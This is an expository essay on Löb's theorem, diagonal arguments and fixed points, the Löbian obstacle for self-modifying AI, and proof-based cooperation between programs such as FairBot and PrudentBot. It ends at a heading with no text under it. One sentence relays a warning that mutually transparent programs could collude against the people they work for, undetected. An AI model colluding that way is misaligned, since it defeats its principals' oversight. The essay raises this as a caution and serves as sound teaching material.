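# Turning the Mechanism Behind an Impossibility Result into a Constructive Tool

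## What an impossibility result is and what it means to reuse its proof

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences from them. The theorem implies that no consistent system with enough arithmetic in it can prove that whatever it proves is true. Now suppose that two computer programs read each other's code, and that each cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that both find a proof and cooperate, even though each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other going first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) describes this cooperation and the limit on what systems can prove as the same phenomenon.

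The limit poses a problem for AI systems that build successors or rewrite themselves. In *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, lecture notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, LaVictoire (2015) imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that acts only if it can show that the action has good consequences. It could build a successor with better deductive abilities, but it cannot work out in advance what a better reasoner will do. It therefore has to rely on general facts about the successor: that it has the same goals, that its deductions are reliable, and that it acts only on what it deduces to be good. But if both machines reason as formal systems, the first can prove that the second's deductions are reliable only if its own are unreliable. This difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, also affects more modest changes. In the logical model of *Problems of Self-reference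 in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a naively designed agent fails to justify "even obviously safe rewrites" of itself.

An impossibility result is a theorem that no object, procedure or agent can satisfy every condition in a stated set. People usually read such a theorem for its conclusion, but the mechanism in its proof can sometimes be used for another purpose. Löb's theorem is one example. Public-key cryptography, which uses the presumed hardness of certain computations to secure messages, is a related and much more familiar example.

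### Proof, truth and provability

A proof in a formal system is a finite list of lines, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a computer can check it. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the natural numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Kurt Gödel showed how to encode sentences and proofs as numbers. Under such an encoding, some sentences of PA are about programs and proofs, including proofs in PA.

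A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces a system that is still consistent but proves a falsehood.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes two similar pieces of notation. "PA ⊢ P" is a claim made outside PA that PA has a proof of P. "□P" is a sentence inside PA which means that some number encodes a proof of P. Because □P is an ordinary arithmetical sentence, it can appear in PA's own proofs.

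Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system that includes PA cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem strengthens it:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem has the hypothesis that PA proves "if P is provable, then P", which sounds like something PA should be able to prove for any P. Critch tests that intuition on the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the distribution of the primes. If PA could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", Löb's theorem would give a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which would be a disaster if the conjecture were false. The Open Logic Project's textbook also states the theorem in contrapositive form. If a theory does not prove P, it does not prove "if P is provable, then P" either. PA therefore proves this implication only when it also proves P itself, so the implication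 adds nothing.

### The game between programs

The Prisoner's Dilemma supplies the other half of the puzzle. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Critch uses, and the row player's payoff first, the game is:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who switches from C to D gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 2, whatever the other player does. Both therefore have a reason to defect, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 2. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither reputation nor revenge can change their reason to defect.

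Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code as input before it chooses. A program can compare the opponent's code with its own, or search for a proof about what the opponent will do. It can also run the opponent's code, although two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. Through a technique called quining, a program can refer to its own code, so it can analyze how an opponent will respond to it in particular.

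*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) makes this exact by defining each player as a formula of PA with one free variable. A player's "source code" is the number that encodes its formula. X cooperates with Y if putting Y's number into X's formula gives a true sentence, and defects if it gives a false one. The program from the opening puzzle is the paper's FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

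### The statement and the mechanism

Physicists call impossibility results no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of such results, defines them as arguments that certain assumptions are jointly incompatible with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be given up. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, also defines them by their form, as a contradiction between what follows from a set of assumptions and a goal or some further background belief. The form matters because a slogan like "fair voting is impossible" leaves out the assumptions. Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. Its conditions are that the rule must accept every possible combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, give no voter dictatorial power, and rank any two options without regard to how people rank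 a third. Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* states that with at least two voters and at least three options, no rule meets all these conditions.

The Löbian obstacle has the same form. No formal system can include PA, be consistent, and prove "□P → P" for every sentence P, where □ now stands for provability in the system itself. Given Löb's theorem, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose some system did all three. It would prove "□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would also prove "0 = 1", which would make it inconsistent.

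The impossibility result here is that the conditions cannot all hold together. The mechanism is the step in the proof that makes them conflict, which converts a proof of "□P → P" into a proof of P. The result covers all sentences together, but the step applies to one sentence at a time and works the same way whether or not its conclusion is desirable. It produces a contradiction when P is "0 = 1" and a proof of cooperation when P is "both programs cooperate".

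How far back to trace the mechanism is partly a matter of choice. The proof of Löb's theorem, for example, uses a sentence that refers to itself. The Open Logic Project introduces this technique with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which a few seemingly harmless steps appear to prove that Santa Claus exists. The theorem itself is easier to use for cooperation between programs, but another application might need the self-referential sentence.

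### Accepting, escaping and reusing

Dardashti stresses that a contradiction among conditions does not settle which of them to give up. Accepting the result means giving up the goal, as the political scientist William Riker did with Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, he and his followers conclude that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Acceptance can be premature, as it was after John von Neumann claimed in 1932 to have proved that no hidden-variable theory could complete quantum mechanics. Physicists largely treated the question as closed for some thirty years. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of his assumptions amounted to the conclusion, but her objection had little effect until John Bell showed in 1966 that the formal proof did not support the informal claim.

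To escape the result is to drop or weaken a premise and keep the goal. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare the premises to the dials of a combination lock: the theorem shows that one setting does not open it, and one can try others. Their example is the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to consult oil companies, local industries and government bodies over land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest. Arrow's theorem seems to forbid a fair way of combining their preferences. But the plans on offer fell into a natural order, and if each party likes a plan less the further it lies from its favourite, many of the combinations of rankings that Arrow's theorem allows for never arise. An odd number of voters is then enough to guarantee a plan that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. (Freeborn and his co-authors suggest that the Service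 could count itself twice to make the number odd, which may not strike the oil company as the fairest part of the procedure.)

Reusing an impossibility result's proof leaves the premises unchanged. FairBot searches for proofs in PA, Löb's theorem still holds for PA, and PA still cannot prove its own soundness. The proof step that caused trouble for Deep Thought is useful here because it is applied to a different sentence.

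Some of the literature on no-go theorems values them for directing attention to the premises that a theorist might change. Dardashti argues that they are at first "best understood as go theorems", and Freeborn and colleagues want to read them for their "how-to" implications. This is good advice about how to escape an impossibility result, but although it sounds like a recommendation to reuse the proof, it does not involve applying any part of the proof elsewhere.

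### Why a judge of success needs the distinction

The right way to check a claim to have overcome an impossibility theorem depends on how it was done. If the solution drops one of the theorem's premises, the check is whether the application can do without that premise. The Forest Service's solution works as long as its plans can be arranged along a single line that everybody recognises. A new plan that splits the parties along some other dimension could make Arrow's theorem apply again.

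Reusing the mechanism behind an impossibility result drops none of the result's premises, so the original obstacle remains. FairBot, for example, does not help Deep Thought. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot is safe from exploitation, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but they assume that PA is sound. PA cannot prove its own soundness, so even for this guarantee the designer needs some other reason to trust PA. Escaping an obstacle can also rule out reusing its mechanism. Moving to a logic in which Löb's theorem fails avoids the Löbian obstacle, but the argument that two FairBots cooperate no longer works there.

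The theorem may also never have applied to the task. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, makes this point about Bell's inequalities, which any locally causal description of certain measurements must satisfy and which quantum mechanics violates. These inequalities count strongly against replacing quantum mechanics with a locally causal theory. Cuffaro argues that results of this type can lose their force when the question is whether someone could build a classical system, such as a computer simulation, that reproduces the same statistics. Building such a system would neither refute Bell's theorem nor reuse its proof.

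### From a proof to a working tool

Reusing a proof's mechanism starts with finding the step that produces the impossibility. The next task is to find a setting where the same effect is useful, which probably takes the most ingenuity. Löb's theorem applies only when PA proves "□P → P", and for most sentences of interest PA has no such proof. A program that acts on proofs is unusual because its code guarantees that if PA proves a certain sentence about what the players do, the program will do its part to make that sentence true, and PA can prove this from the code.

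The mechanism must then be made to work with limited computation. A logician can assume a search through infinitely many proofs, but a program that runs such a search and finds nothing never makes its move. Critch therefore had to prove a new version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length before he could claim cooperation for programs that halt. The next step is testing. Two of the FairBot researchers wrote software that checked their paper's results. This guards against mistakes in the logic, but no proof about the theorem's formulas can establish whether deployed programs resemble them.

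Last, a designer has to ask who else can use the tool. Cooperation looks like a pure gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the payoffs count only the two players. Levine warns that programs transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for, in ways that humans can neither match nor detect.

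## Finding the reusable step in an impossibility proof

A typical impossibility proof assumes, among other premises, that the impossible thing exists. It then uses a lemma to derive a consequence that contradicts a known fact. The lemma often shows how to construct an object, and it holds wherever its own premises do.

Georg Cantor's diagonal argument is short enough to take apart completely. Suppose someone offers a table that supposedly contains every possible row of 0s and 1s, with as many rows as columns:

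| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **row 0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **row 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **row 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each entry gives 1, 0, 1. This row is missing from the table because it differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2. Counting also shows that three rows cannot cover all eight possibilities, but the diagonal argument works for infinite tables too. Adding the missing row does not complete the table, because the same argument applies to each new row at its own diagonal entry, as Higuchi (2025) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*.

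### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

Write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x, and let g be any operation that turns entries into entries. In Cantor's argument, g swaps 0 and 1. Now apply g to every entry on the diagonal, which gives the row h(x) = g(E(x, x)). Suppose that h is in the table after all, as row a. Then E(a, x) = h(x) in every column x, and in column a this means that

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

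So g leaves the entry E(a, a) unchanged, which makes that entry a fixed point of g. This is the lemma, and it is not contradictory. The contradiction in Cantor's proof comes only from the further fact that swapping 0 and 1 changes every entry.

In 1969, F. William Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* proposed that the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski are all cases of one theorem. Lawvere stated it in category theory, an abstract language for structures and the maps between them. In 2003, Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restated it using only sets and functions. If a table lists every function from its column labels to its entries, then every operation on the entries has a fixed point, an entry it leaves unchanged. The contrapositive is logically equivalent, so if some operation on the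 entries has no fixed point, no such table exists. The first form gives you a fixed point, while the contrapositive proves that a table is impossible.

### What an operation without a fixed point rules out

Alan Turing's halting problem is to write a program, Halt, that can tell whether any given program eventually halts on any given input. The rows of the table are programs, the columns are inputs, and each entry records whether the program halts on the input. Programs are text, so they can also be inputs.

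If Halt existed, a program D could use it to check whether a given program x halts on its own text, then run forever if x halts and stop if it does not. D's row would be the diagonal with every entry flipped. But D is a program, so its row is in the table, and at the entry where D runs on its own text, D would halt if and only if it does not halt, so Halt cannot exist.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem fits the same table. The rows are now formulas of PA with one free variable, and the columns are the numbers that encode them. An entry is 1 if PA proves the sentence made by putting the column's number into the row's formula. Some formula G is true of a formula's number exactly when PA does not prove the sentence made by putting that number into that formula. If PA proved all true sentences and no false ones, G's row would be the flipped diagonal, and the entry in G's row at G's own number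 would again have to equal its opposite. So if PA is sound, it leaves some true sentence unproved.

### What a complete listing provides

The positive form of the theorem seems useless at first because interesting cases where it applies are not easy to find, as Bauer (2019) notes in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*. In ordinary set theory, if the entries can take two different values, b₀ and b₁, then the operation that sends b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀ has no fixed point. A table can therefore list every function only if all its entries are the same, which makes the fixed point trivial.

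Yanofsky observes, however, that the theorem assumes every row is in the table, but the proof uses this assumption only for the row h, which comes from applying g to the diagonal. One can also consider only a class of functions, such as the computable ones, and ask whether h is in that class.

Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, removes another assumption. Lawvere's statement assumes that one can recover each member of a pair from the pair, but the proof only duplicates an input. Roberts's version therefore covers settings that Lawvere's does not. One such setting allows only functions that send finitely many inputs to any one output, which rules out recovering the first member of a pair because infinitely many pairs share the same first member. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a proof, because the useful step may have premises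 that are easy to satisfy even when the theorem's premises are impossible to satisfy.

Programs satisfy them. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for any computable procedure h that turns programs into programs, there is a program n that behaves exactly as h(n) does. The proof is the diagonal calculation again:

1. For each program m, let s(m) be the program that runs m on m's own text, applies h to the output, and runs the result.
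2. Writing s(m) only takes inserting the text of m into a template, so some program t does it: given m, t outputs s(m).
3. Let n be the output of t when it runs on its own text, so that n = s(t).
4. By step 1, n runs t on t's own text, applies h to the output, and runs the result. But that output is n, so n runs h(n).

A fixed point exists even if h changes a program so that it adds 1 to whatever the original would have returned. No number equals itself plus 1, but a program that never halts returns no number, so it behaves exactly like its modified version.

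According to *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* (2024), Kleene found the fixed point in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which it arises naturally, and then translated it to computable functions. The theorem therefore did not start out as a by-product of an impossibility proof. Lawvere's theorem shows that Kleene's construction and Turing's argument share a step. However, as *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (2016) brings out, Lawvere's proof closely matches a weaker version of Kleene's theorem, which is about operations on what programs compute. Kleene's stronger version also covers operations on the text of programs, which might treat two programs differently even if they always give the same answers. A program that prints itself needs the stronger version.

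In logic, the same construction gives the diagonal lemma. For any property E that a formula of PA can express, the lemma provides a sentence C such that PA proves C ↔ E(⌜C⌝), where ⌜C⌝ is the number that encodes C. In words, C is true if and only if its own number has property E. To build C, let d(x) be the number of the sentence you get by substituting x into the formula that x encodes. Let G(x) be the formula E(d(x)), and let C be G(⌜G⌝). Then C is the claim that E holds of d(⌜G⌝), which is the number of C.

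The choice of E determines C. If E is "has no proof in PA", C is a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which is how Yanofsky arrives at Gödel's theorem. If PA had a formula for "is not true", using it as E would produce a contradiction, so PA has no such formula, which is Tarski's theorem. If E is "if this is provable, then P", C is the central sentence in Löb's proof.

A less famous choice, which Yanofsky credits to Rohit Parikh, is "has no proof shorter than n symbols". If the resulting sentence were false, it would have a short proof, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true. Checking every shorter candidate proof proves it, but any proof must have at least n symbols. Yet there is a short proof that the sentence is provable. If it had no proof, it would have no short one, so it would be true and the finite check would prove it, a contradiction.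 Since n can be enormous, a proof that the sentence is provable can be far shorter than any proof of the sentence itself.

### A program that prints itself

It seems that a program cannot print its own text, since a program containing a full copy of its text would also have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. Yanofsky describes the same worry about John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, where you would seem to need a machine's description before you had the machine.

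A sentence by the philosopher W. V. Quine suggests how a text can refer to itself without a word like "this". The sentence consists of the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation", preceded by a copy of that phrase in quotation marks. It needs only one quoted copy because it uses the same text twice, once as a quotation and once as an instruction.

In the programming language Python, this takes two lines:

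```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, s, which is the text of the whole program with a gap, written %r, where the stored text should go. In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign. The expression s % s fills the gap with a quoted copy of s, producing the program's two lines, which the program then prints. Filling a template with itself is the diagonal step because it corresponds to reading the table at row s and column s.

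Kleene's theorem guarantees that this works in any general-purpose programming language. If h is the procedure that turns a program into another program that only prints the first one's text, then a fixed point of h prints its own text. Printing is the simplest use, but a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with any other text. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022), which calls Kleene's result the Fundamental Theorem of Computation, gives a self-printing program as its first example and a virus as its second.

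### CliqueBot

A program in the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code receives its opponent's text but not its own. With the template trick, it can reconstruct its own text and compare the two:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef play(opponent):\n    me = s %% s\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
def play(opponent):
    me = s % s
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

This is CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Howard and McAfee, who each presented such a program, and to Tennenholtz, who later reached the same result in multi-agent systems research. In Barasz and colleagues' version, players are formulas of PA, and the diagonal lemma serves the same purpose as the template here.

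Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one owner submits a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also safe from exploitation, since it cooperates only with a program that will also cooperate.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares its opponent's text with its own. Adding a comment to one copy, or even a blank line at the end, makes the two copies defect against each other, although they otherwise behave the same. (The version above works only if its file does not end with a line break, because the reconstructed text does not.) A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would then have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust in advance. FairBot also uses the diagonal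 lemma to refer to itself, but it searches for a proof instead of comparing text, so it can cooperate with programs that look nothing like it.

### Proofs that generate counterexamples

Turing's argument proves that every halting checker fails somewhere, and it also provides a way to find a failure. For any program that always answers "halts" or "does not halt", the recipe for D produces a specific case that the program gets wrong, so there is no need to test the checker on a long list of programs.

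The same can sometimes be done for theorems about how much computation a problem needs. A Boolean circuit takes bits as input and combines them with gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In 1974 Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that a circuit for the parity of n bits needs at least 3(n − 1) gates, not counting NOT gates. His method, gate elimination, is to fix an input bit, remove the gates this makes redundant, and repeat the argument on the smaller circuit.

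*Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) turns Schnorr's proof into an algorithm. Given any circuit with fewer than 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates, the algorithm efficiently finds an input on which the circuit gets the parity wrong.

For n = 2 the bound is three gates, and the circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) meets it. A circuit with two gates must fail. Take (x OR y) AND (NOT x):

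| x | y | parity | circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit fails when x = 1 and y = 0. The algorithm finds this by trying all four inputs, but the reason for the failure is more useful than the search. In any two-gate circuit without redundant gates, the last gate takes x or y directly as an input, perhaps through a NOT. Setting that bit to the right value fixes the gate's output, because an input of 0 forces an AND to output 0 and an input of 1 forces an OR to output 1. Flipping the other bit then changes the parity but not the circuit's output, so the circuit must be wrong for one of that bit's two values. Here x = 1 forces the output to 0, and the error is at y = 0.

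For larger n, the algorithm picks a gate that reads two of the input bits directly, say p and q. If p feeds no other gate, fixing q can force this gate's output, and p no longer matters. If p also feeds the circuit's output gate, fixing p can make the whole circuit constant. Either way, the circuit now ignores at least one unfixed bit. The algorithm fills in the remaining bits arbitrarily and tries both values of the ignored bit. One of the two resulting inputs is a counterexample.

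Otherwise p feeds a second gate whose output goes to a third. Fixing p to force the second gate's output makes all three gates redundant. The remaining circuit has n − 1 input bits and fewer than 3(n − 2) gates, which is again too small, so the algorithm repeats. It reaches two bits after at most n − 2 rounds. For 100 bits, that is at most 98 rounds, while trying every input could take about 10³⁰ attempts.

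Each step of the algorithm corresponds to a step in Schnorr's proof. Where Schnorr argues that a circuit with a certain shape could not compute parity, the algorithm uses that shape to find the error. Carmosino and colleagues also had to show that the order of simplifications does not matter, so the algorithm can apply any available simplification without searching for the best one.

The result is interesting because, according to the paper, no one had previously extracted such an algorithm from a gate elimination proof. Nobody needs the algorithm to find bad parity circuits, since good ones are easy to build. The paper leaves open which other gate elimination proofs allow this. Some of them use much more complicated combinatorial objects, though they follow the same pattern of simplification and induction.

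### When extraction is out of reach

Some proofs have no obvious step to extract. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most functions of n bits need circuits with close to 2ⁿ/n gates. He counted the smaller circuits and found too few to compute most functions, which proves that hard functions exist but doesn't identify any.

*Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies which results of this general type come with a counterexample generator, which it calls a refuter. It shows that finding a refuter can be very hard even when the lower bound is easy to prove.

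One example involves sampling. Suppose the share of 1s in a long string of bits is either below 1/2 − ε or above 1/2 + ε. By a standard result, a randomized algorithm must read on the order of 1/ε² bits to decide which, or roughly 10,000 if ε is one percent. Yet for sufficiently small ε, a sufficiently simple refuter for algorithms that read fewer bits would prove the most famous open conjecture in computer science, P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly.

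The proof starts by assuming the opposite, that P = NP. Then any string that a very simple refuter prints can be described by a small circuit that computes its bits. An algorithm could feasibly learn a good approximation of this circuit by reading relatively few bits of the string, on the order of 1/ε times a smaller factor. It could then sample the learned circuit as often as needed without reading the string again, and it would give the right answer on every string the refuter could print. So if a refuter of this kind defeats all such algorithms, P ≠ NP.

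Chen and colleagues show that any proof of P ≠ NP, or of many other major conjectured separations, would guarantee the existence of refuters, which are algorithms that generate counterexamples. They conclude that a refuter is worth aiming for when proving a lower bound, because the results researchers most want would have to come with one.

In other cases, an algorithm provably fails, but no fast deterministic refuter can produce an input on which it fails. Call a string incompressible if no program much shorter than the string prints it within a certain time limit. For suitable limits, no fast algorithm can recognise all the incompressible strings. For example, an algorithm that always answers "compressible" is wrong about every incompressible string, but no fast deterministic refuter can print one. If a refuter did, then the refuter and the string's length would together form a short program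 that prints the string, so the string would be compressible.

### Fixed points, counterexamples and gaps in cost

What a proof yields limits what one can build from it. A fixed point is useful for designing a program that has to refer to itself or its own effects, as CliqueBot does. A counterexample generator is useful for testing a claimed solution, or for improving it by finding where it fails.

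A hardness result can also give one party a computational advantage over others. Much of cryptography relies on tasks that are hard for everyone except the holder of some secret. This advantage depends only on the task being hard, so people can use it before anyone has proved that it is. To get a fixed point or a counterexample generator, by contrast, someone has to find the step in a proof that constructs it.

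## Löb's theorem: from a limit on self-trust to a proof of cooperation

For any sentence P, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence C that PA proves equivalent to "if C is provable, then P". Löb's proof uses C to turn a proof of □P → P into a proof of P. It also needs three facts about provability in PA:

- Necessitation: if PA proves A, it also proves □A. A computer can check a proof of A line by line, and PA can carry out the same check.
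- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has a proof of A → B and a proof of A is one step away from a proof of B.
- Introspection: PA proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, proved inside PA.

Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then each of the following lines is a theorem of PA:

1. C → (□C → P), which is one half of the equivalence that defines C.
2. □(C → (□C → P)), from line 1 by necessitation.
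3. □C → □(□C → P), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □C → (□□C → □P), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □C → □□C, by introspection.
6. □C → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □C → P, from line 6 and the assumption that □P → P.
8. C, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □C, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 7 uses the assumption. The first six lines hold for every P, even a false one. If P is "0 = 1", for example, C amounts to "C has no proof", which is Gödel's sentence, and line 6 means that PA can prove C only if it can also prove a contradiction. The argument stops there, because PA cannot infer a contradiction from "a contradiction is provable". The sentence in the informal Santa Claus argument refers to its own truth instead of its own provability, so that argument doesn't need this inference and appears to prove any statement.

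### An agent that has to trust its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what the theorem means for self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent is one that will approve building agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, explains their interest in proofs. If each modification carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a million modifications carry about a 63 percent chance. A mathematical proof adds no such risk at each step, provided that its axioms are true.

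Suppose that agent A reasons in a formal system S and takes an action only if S proves that the action serves its goal. A is deciding whether to build agent B, which will follow the same rule with a system T. Like Deep Thought, A cannot foresee what its successor will do. A knows only that if B takes some action b, then T proves "b serves the goal". To approve B, A therefore needs S to prove the following for every action b that B might take:

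if T proves "b serves the goal", then b serves the goal.

If T is the same system as S, this is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so S must already prove "b serves the goal" for every b on the list, including blowing up the laboratory. S is then useless for choosing between actions. Giving B a stronger system does not help, because trusting everything T proves would then include trusting everything S proves.

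A can approve B if B's system is strictly weaker than A's. Let S₀ be PA, let S₁ be PA plus the axiom "if S₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P, and let S₂ and S₃ each add the same kind of axioms about the system before. An agent that reasons in S₃ can approve a successor that reasons in S₂, which can approve one in S₁, which can approve one in S₀. The agent in S₀ cannot approve any successor that reasons in PA. Each generation can prove less than the one that built it, although self-improvement is meant to produce more capable successors. The same problem arises when an agent considers whether to rely on its own future conclusions.

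A later critique, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, notes that the usual argument pessimistically assumes that B might output any formula. This makes the conclusion more dramatic, since S would then prove every formula and be inconsistent. But the difficulty arises even without this assumption, as long as B's possible actions include one that A should not be able to prove good.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle for some logical agents, although they describe the underlying puzzles in their abstract as "only partially addressed". Their extension to agents that reason with probabilities was very crude.

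### FairBot and the circle of two implications

FairBot satisfies the assumption of Löb's theorem without assuming that PA is sound. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof of P and cooperates if it finds one. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. Each FairBot's search therefore finds a proof, and both cooperate.

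This short argument relies on the two programs being the same, which Barasz and colleagues call a "tidy logical accident". Their longer proof treats them as two programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Each line is again a theorem of PA:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
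3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Neither program has to go first, because the proof exists whether or not anyone runs the programs, and each program finds it by its own search. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished 2012 draft.

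The proof uses only the two implications in line 1, so the programs can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems. Suppose that FairBot₁ uses a system S₁ and FairBot₂ a system S₂, that each system includes PA, and that this is provable in PA. If PA proves "A and B", then S₁ proves B, so FairBot₁ cooperates, and S₂ proves A, so FairBot₂ cooperates. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, which gives line 4. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of "A and B" in PA, and both programs can find it because both systems include PA.

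Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other. In Barasz and colleagues' example, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", and the other uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". They still cooperate because the proof they find uses neither axiom.

However, the choice of system affects whether FairBot is safe from exploitation. Consider an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves "0 = 1". Since PA is consistent, this opponent always defects. But a FairBot whose system includes the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0. Two programs can therefore cooperate even if their systems share very little, but each is protected from exploitation only if its own system proves no false statements about its opponents.

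### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

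CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests. With the payoffs used so far, the two programs get the following against each opponent:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second test has to use a stronger system than PA because showing that a proof-searching program will defect requires knowing that PA is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also had a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Ruling out such a proof therefore depends on PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove but PA+1 has as an axiom. If PrudentBot ran its second test in PA, it would never find a proof that FairBot or another PrudentBot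 defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both.

With PA+1, another PrudentBot passes the second test, and PA can check the proof. Only the first test remains, under which each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does. This gives the same two implications as before, so Löb's theorem applies and the PrudentBots cooperate. If the second test used a system well above PA+1, more opponents would pass it, and Barasz and colleagues note that this would not make PrudentBot less safe.

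Something like the test against a third party is provably necessary. Suppose a program X decides using only what PA can prove about how its opponent treats X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

Barasz and colleagues argue that a program should take advantage of CooperateBot. They compare the choice to that of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The cold virus could have mutated into something that hospitalized its host and possibly started an outbreak, but it did not. Technically, the virus has cooperated, but few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

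No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. An opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's behaviour, however sensible. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no satisfactory way to exclude such opponents from a definition of optimal play.

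### Why the same theorem hurts in one place and helps in another

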